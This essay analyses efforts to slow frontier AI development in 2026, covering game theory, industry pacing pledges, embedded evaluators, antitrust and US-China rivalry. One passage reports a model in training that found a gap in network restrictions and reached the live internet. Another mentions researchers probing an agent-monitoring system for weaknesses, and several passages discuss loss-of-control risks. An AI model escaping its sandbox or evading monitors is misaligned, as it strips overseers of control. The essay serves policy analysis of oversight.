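Motives are hard to observe, so it makes more sense to look at what the rules do and how their sponsors behave when the rules work against them. The clearest sign that a company shaped rules for safety would be its continued support for them after a regulator used them to delay its own model. Other signs would be that the government chose and paid the evaluators, that they published findings that embarrassed the company, and that new developers kept reaching the frontier. Signs that the company sought an advantage would include federal rules that override stricter state ones, protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, and thresholds that move whenever a rival gets close.

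Anthropic's record is mixed on these tests. SB 53 required little that the company wasn't already doing, so supporting it was a small concession. The November outline is a larger one, because it would let a regulator block Anthropic's releases and would keep state laws and liability in place. Yet a month earlier the company's lobbyists had been promoting a bill and had to promise to revise its terms on state law. The text Anthropic backs when Congress starts negotiating will be better evidence than the essay.

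Meta and the other signatories of the Accord face a simpler test at the end of December, the deadline for hiring their auditors. It would be a good sign if the auditors had the right to publish their findings. If only the board sees the findings, outsiders will know little more than that an audit took place.

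## Can competing companies slow down together?

A federal law could make every American frontier company slow down at the same time, but Congress hasn't passed one. Without one, a company that wants to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary company with the hacking model, has one serious rival, Alder, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is Larch's payoff and the second is Alder's. (All the numbers are invented.)

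| | Alder slows | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| Larch slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larch races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alder slows, Larch gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Alder races, Larch gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Larch does better by racing either way, and so does Alder. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

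Now suppose both firms are more afraid of losing control of what they build, so the payoff for racing ahead of a slower rival falls from 4 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Alder slows | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| Larch slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Larch races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Larch now does best by slowing if Alder slows and by racing if Alder races, which makes this an assurance game. If Larch thinks Alder will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so Larch should slow only if *p* is above one half. Two firms that would both prefer to slow down together can end up racing because each thinks the other is only 40% likely to slow.

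In the assurance game, reliable news that Alder has slowed down is enough to make Larch slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same news makes no difference by itself, because Larch still gains 1 by racing. Verification helps there only if cheating is punished. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be more than 4, the whole payoff for racing alone, to outweigh that gain. Alder can also punish cheating by going back to racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

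We can't tell from executives' statements which game their companies are in. Companies in either game would rather slow together than race together, so they have reason to call for a joint slowdown. Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others at the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A company in the assurance game would mean it, but a company in the prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing and then keep racing while the others slowed down.

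### Earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974 eleven biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

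Asilomar is probably the best example of competitors stopping together without a law. But the biologists were competing mainly for credit, and no one lost a business over a few months' delay. Many of the people able to do the experiments knew one another, and a major funder could later withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, but they have no common funder and far more money at stake.

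In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but nobody outside the company could check, and rivals had no reason to treat his statement as a commitment. Most signatories didn't run a frontier lab, so they had no frontier training of their own to pause.

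Katja Grace had argued a few months earlier, in the 2022 essay on slowing down AI, that people restrain valuable technologies more often than technologists assume. Grace's examples include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccines against strep A. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines for about three decades, while the disease killed around 500,000 people a year. Grace was particularly struck that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement holds them back. Grace also questions whether AI is an arms race at all, since winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. That is a reason to think the second table fits better than the first.

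These cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that competitors can arrange it among themselves, because the restraint came mainly from regulators, public disgust or a shortage of customers. The strep vaccine also shows that restraint can be a harmful mistake.

### Who signed, and who stopped

The people who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing were much closer to the decisions than the 2023 signatories had been. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put the number at more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They also asked for less, wanting the government only to help develop the tools for a slowdown.

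The signatories agreed on little else. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan would be better than panicking in a crisis.

Meanwhile, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided on its own to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling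 responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

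In both payoff tables, slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company, yet OpenAI did it twice. The most likely explanation is that a short pause harms a company less than the tables assume, while training a model in an environment it can escape from harms it more. Companies may therefore not need to coordinate to pause briefly after an accident, but it doesn't follow that one of them would pause alone for a year.

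### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing frontier AI development. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not happen strictly in order, but called the first the key to verification because evaluators inside a company could tell whether it was keeping to the agreed limits.

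*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Business Standard notes that he also linked the essay to his own July proposal for an industry standards body, which would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

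Of the three replies, only Altman's made a new commitment, which was to let others watch. None of the three executives named a training run they would postpone or a limit they would accept. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed with slowing down at all, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

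The first payoff table also describes two companies trying to fix prices. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both would earn more if neither did. Competition law prohibits this kind of cooperation because customers are better off when companies compete. A court could see an agreement to build less capable models, or to release them later, as no different from any other agreement to restrict output.

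This worry predates the 2026 calls to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors would attract antitrust scrutiny, and cites a request from Anthropic for official guidance on what is allowed. In September 2026 Amodei went further and said the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That month, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to get an exemption through Congress. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

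Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver. Even OpenAI didn't back Amodei on the waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

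Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because talking about safety and agreeing to slow down are legally different. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An AI company can probably warn its rivals about a model's escape route on similar grounds. But a slowdown would involve competitors coordinating the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether they may do that.

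Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but companies can get around it without a general exemption. They can describe a specific agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A company can also slow down on its own and say so publicly, although a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is legally riskier. Congress can also set the limits itself, in which case companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

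### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees embedded as evaluators had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

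METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment that has not fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. OpenAI had promised the same access, but the only OpenAI project METR lists for October was much narrower than that. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

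The small number of evaluators is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. Krell is probably right about a full audit, since six people can't read everything a company's researchers and AI agents produce. But verifying a pause is a much smaller job. A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so someone with access to internal systems should be able to tell whether one has started.

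Rivals also have to believe the evaluators. A separate METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests how much they would have to take on trust. METR had about 11 weeks with internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was behind the company's acceleration would give others a road map for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold methods, but not to withhold a short statement of whether a company has begun a training run, which is all a rival needs to know before matching a pause.

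### How much did Anthropic slow down?

METR estimated in its November report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

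The figures show how much acceleration there was to reverse, but they don't show that Amodei broke his word, because they run only to October and much of the acceleration came before his September essay. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data.) If Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace every year, and makes none for six weeks of one year, it still makes about 1.8 years' worth that year. To get back to the old pace through delays alone, it would have to stop for half of every year.

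Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a serious sacrifice for a lab with a three-month lead, but it would provide only about 6–12% of the one or two extra years he hopes to gain for alignment, and only if no rival uses the time to get ahead.

Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay different from OpenAI's pauses, and better evidence that a company will slow down before something goes wrong.

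Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research if the model advances the frontier. If the company trains such a model every two months, its best model is unavailable for that work almost a quarter of the time. But staff can keep using the previous model, and safety research is exempt, so the slowdown is smaller than that.

The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look, because companies decide to train a model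 months before they sell it. A slowdown that began in September would mostly affect the models released in 2027. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described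 its September pause as having a "real competitive cost". According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards, which would keep a careful company from falling behind its competitors.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, though better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean.

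A common measure would make pacing less vague, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Pachocki, who first presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable by training it to reason. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

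Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The payoff tables suggest that the lack of checks and penalties is the serious problem. Companies in an assurance game may not trust one another enough to slow down without checks, and companies in a prisoner's dilemma will cheat without penalties. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between labs, whose legality is unclear under existing antitrust guidance. Amodei would rely on a law, which avoids the antitrust problem but has to pass Congress.

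### Motives

Some critics think these announcements are mainly for investors. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay was published, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

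The prospectus makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in one. The prospectus also includes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A real delay gives the company's safety staff more time, even though good publicity may well have influenced when and how Amodei announced it to everyone else. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026).

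Ferguson's suspicion that the leaders want to protect their position fits the industry's request for an exemption better than it fits Anthropic's delay. An exemption that let three or four companies set the industry's pace could easily protect them from newcomers, whereas Anthropic delayed alone and gave every rival six weeks to catch up. That is a reason to judge the delay more generously.

Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A six-week delay is a small response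 to a risk that size. Amodei answers that careful developers can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would find out that it was wrong.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The payoff tables assume that both companies prefer slowing together to racing together. Amodei has expressed that preference about pacing, but he calls a pause undesirable partly because of the benefits AI could bring, which a joint pause would also sacrifice. If he would reject even a joint pause, evaluators and antitrust waivers could help companies agree to slow down somewhat, but they couldn't get Anthropic to stop.

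## Does rivalry between countries make slowing down more dangerous?

If every American company slowed down together, companies in China could carry on. Drexler's old worry about handing the lead to a more repressive state now has a version about superintelligence, which rests on three premises: that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage, that China won't slow down if the United States does, and that a Chinese system would be worse for the world than an American one, either because of what the government would do with it or because its builders would be less careful.

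### A lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential early version of the argument in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He wanted the US government to take charge of the final stages of development and protect the weights and methods from spies.

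Safety was one of his reasons. Like Drexler, he wanted a lead large enough to allow for caution, and he thought a lead of a year or two would leave some time for alignment. He also hoped a clear lead would persuade China to accept a deal in which the United States shared the peaceful benefits.

By September 2026 the US government had adopted the goal of winning the AI race, but not the idea of using its lead to slow down. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that rushed regulation would mean losing the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. After a summit with Xi Jinping that month, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him estimating that the US leads by at least a year, perhaps a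 year and a half, and by two years according to some people.

Trump's estimate is a better argument for slowing down than against it. If the United States is eighteen months ahead, it could stop for six months and still be a year ahead. The same pause would erase a lead of only four months, but with a lead that small the country couldn't be confident of winning even if it kept going.

### How bad would losing be?

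The three premises matter to different degrees, and a small calculation shows how they interact. Say that launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of disaster whoever does it, and that the United States has a 90% chance of being first if it races. If it slows down for a year, the risk from an American launch falls to 15%, but its chance of being first falls to 75%. Count a safe American success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a safe Chinese success as *v*. (All the numbers are invented.)

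- Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8*v*, or 0.72 + 0.08*v*.
- Slowing is worth 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.8*v*, or about 0.64 + 0.2*v*.

Slowing is better if *v* is above about 0.69, meaning that a Chinese success would be more than about 69% as good as an American one. Somebody who thinks it would be only half as good should therefore race. But if the slowdown lowers the American chance of being first only to 85%, slowing is better even when *v* is zero, meaning that a Chinese success would be worth nothing. The choice therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as the character of the Chinese government.

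Amodei has reasons for putting *v* low. A critical essay, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, quotes his descriptions of China as a "high-tech surveillance state" and of a possible global dictatorship that uses AI to watch everybody. These are serious worries, but they depend on the AI obeying the people who built it, because a superintelligence that obeys nobody is equally bad whichever country builds it.

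The claim that Chinese developers would be more careless has less support. DeepSeek got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but so did the American company xAI, and the Hugging Face breach happened at OpenAI.

A decisive advantage would also require more than a better model. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. Katzke and Futerman say the gain in military power would have to come very suddenly, since other states could keep up with a gradual one, and would have to prevent an opponent from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

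Some analysts fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence able to stop every missile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report this fear and a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Nobody can settle that now, but a government could get nervous without being sure that its deterrent is about to fail.

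### What rivals would do about a winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race argument but argue that they support a different conclusion. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, China can see that too and would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. It might use spies, cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories.

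They allow three exceptions. The rival might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think it could still win. The race argument already depends on governments understanding the stakes, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. That leaves the third exception, a close race, which the United States can't count on winning.

Winning the race wouldn't end the danger. A system strong enough to beat the great powers' armies would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden growth in capabilities that makes it decisive also makes it harder to control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge would have more power than American democracy could easily restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a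 trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the assurance game between Larch and Alder.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a similar view of a bid for dominance. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, who rely on agreement, they rely on threats. They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens them, using methods that range from covert sabotage of a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

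These writers would therefore use a lead differently. Aschenbrenner would use it to reach superintelligence first while leaving time for safety work. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to stay competitive in chips and military technology and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but not to seek a monopoly on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also think a country can safely pursue a general technological advantage, but should negotiate to avoid a race to superintelligence.

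The threat of sabotage seems an unreliable basis for stability. A government would have to recognise the dangerous project in time, which could be hard because software that improves itself runs on the same chips as software that answers customers' emails. The government might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. Even if it destroyed a data centre, the people who worked there would still know the methods. But the threat requires no treaty, so it could restrain governments that don't trust each other enough to sign one.

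American companies have been announcing for months that AI does a growing share of their research, and there is no public sign that China has tried to disable their data centres. China may not believe the announcements. It may also think it can catch up, which is Katzke and Futerman's third exception. If so, a rival that is close behind has less reason to start a fight, which is an advantage of a narrow gap that the simplest race models leave out. Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead would give American researchers more time, but it would also give Beijing more reason to interrupt them.

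### The missile gap

The missile race after Sputnik, one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, shows how a country can misjudge its rival and why the mistake can last. American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, satellite photographs helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

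President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for some time, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to produce the highest estimates. So secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, and some of the people best placed to correct it benefited from it.

The United States kept building missiles after it corrected the estimate, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union now knew that the Americans had discovered how far behind it was, and in 1962 it put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to compensate. By 1972 it had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054. The Soviet Union now had the lead that Kennedy had warned about, and the American response to the imaginary gap probably helped to create it.

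An AI gap is harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise. In the same month that Trump claimed a lead of a year or more, The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) described Chinese models as just as capable as American ones by some measures. Comparisons of public models put the gap at about four months. These claims could all be true if they refer to different things, such as the models that American companies keep in-house, the price of a finished task or the score on a particular test.

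Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to win a race could instead start one. But intentions are weaker evidence than photographs of launch sites, and they can change within a year. Chinese companies could also catch up by continuing their current work, even if Beijing never decides to race.

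In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It makes precautions look like a way to lose and people who want to talk to the other side look naive, and it may convince the other side to start racing. They wanted people to describe safe AI as something countries can achieve only together. They gave the example of pooling data on accidents and near-accidents involving autonomous cars, in a passage quoted in *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*.

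Data on car accidents are easy for two rival governments to share, because they help everybody and give nobody a military advantage. Incident reports are probably the closest equivalent for frontier models, since they also reveal little about how to build a better model. Publishing training methods would be much harder for either government to accept.

Governments can talk about AI in cooperative terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 by the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. None of the documents used the language of race and rivalry when discussing AI. However, every member has to approve such documents, so they rarely describe any member as a rival. During the same period, the United States introduced its main controls on exporting AI chips to China.

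### Would the work move abroad?

The displacement argument is that limits in one country move AI development to another. This could happen because companies and researchers leave, or because foreign competitors overtake the ones that stay.

Frontier companies can't easily leave the United States. In 2000, Yudkowsky could plausibly talk about moving his small project to Australia, but a frontier company needs a data centre that takes years to build and chips that the US government can stop from being exported. A badly written law could still push some work abroad. If it covered only data centres in the United States, companies could train their models in the Gulf. A law that covered American companies and American chips anywhere in the world would leave them few places to go.

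Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and some already have. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the careers of researchers who published at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. These figures are old, but no American law limited training at the time, so researchers must have had other reasons to move. A slowdown might lead more of them to leave, although people who want to train the largest models still need to go where the chips are.

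A bigger worry is that Chinese developers could overtake American ones that had paused. How soon they could do so depends partly on how much they now borrow from American models. In testimony to the Senate in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, said Chinese companies used distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) to make up for a shortage of computing power and stay "right on our heels". He described this as free-riding on American investment. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation efforts.

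American officials and companies usually cite distillation as a reason to be tougher on China. But it also weakens the case against slowing down, because Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs paused. Both Anthropic and the agencies have reasons to stress how much China borrows, so it would be unwise to count on Chinese progress stalling. Still, people can't consistently argue both that China depends heavily on American models and that an American slowdown wouldn't affect it.

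### Buying time with export controls

Amodei's answer to the risk of being overtaken is to slow China's progress while American companies pace their own. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres elsewhere. He had also defended export controls in early 2025, after DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that this made the controls more important, because developers who learn to train more cheaply still get better models by using more chips.

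A rough calculation suggests how long controls can delay a rival. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, though it could identify only a small part of the world's total. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, a developer with a fifth of the computing power is about fifteen months behind.

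The gap between public models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Distillation, published research and unreleased American models probably account for some of the difference, and a Chinese company can also concentrate its chips on one model. So chip controls probably slow Chinese developers, but by less than the hardware gap suggests. Over time, they also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

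Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. He uses the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard may race while the leader pauses, and argues that the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That goes too far, because the size of the lead is also one of the model's four variables, and a laggard with no hope of overtaking has little reason to race. But he is right that convincing Chinese leaders of the danger makes them more willing to agree to slow down, while export controls make them suspect that slowing down is a trick to keep them behind.

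The controls might be more useful as something to trade. The United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for monitoring of how China uses them. This would give China a reason to accept inspectors, but it would shrink the lead the controls had protected.

### How Beijing responded, and the hotline

Chinese officials and state media saw the pacing proposal mainly as an attempt to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the newspaper also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

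None of this shows whether China would agree to slow down on equal terms, since nobody had offered them. Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* quotes Xi telling Trump that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same.

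The summit produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither government agreed to any limits. Both described the channel and the dialogue in nearly the same words and scheduled the next exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The hotline could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese banks, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American data centres and might reasonably blame the US government. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But US officials can't explain an incident they haven't heard about, and OpenAI took about a week to understand the Hugging Face breach. The hotline's usefulness therefore depends on the quality of incident reporting in each country.

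Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than seven weeks later, they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The two governments reached both agreements despite deeply distrusting each other, though the hotline didn't cause the treaty.

### What could inspectors count?

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreement of 1972. Sinha criticises Amodei by pointing out that earlier arms treaties restricted what other countries could detect. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground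 tests, which were harder to detect. Sinha notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

The level that is easiest to agree on may not be the easiest to check. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons could fail in the same way.

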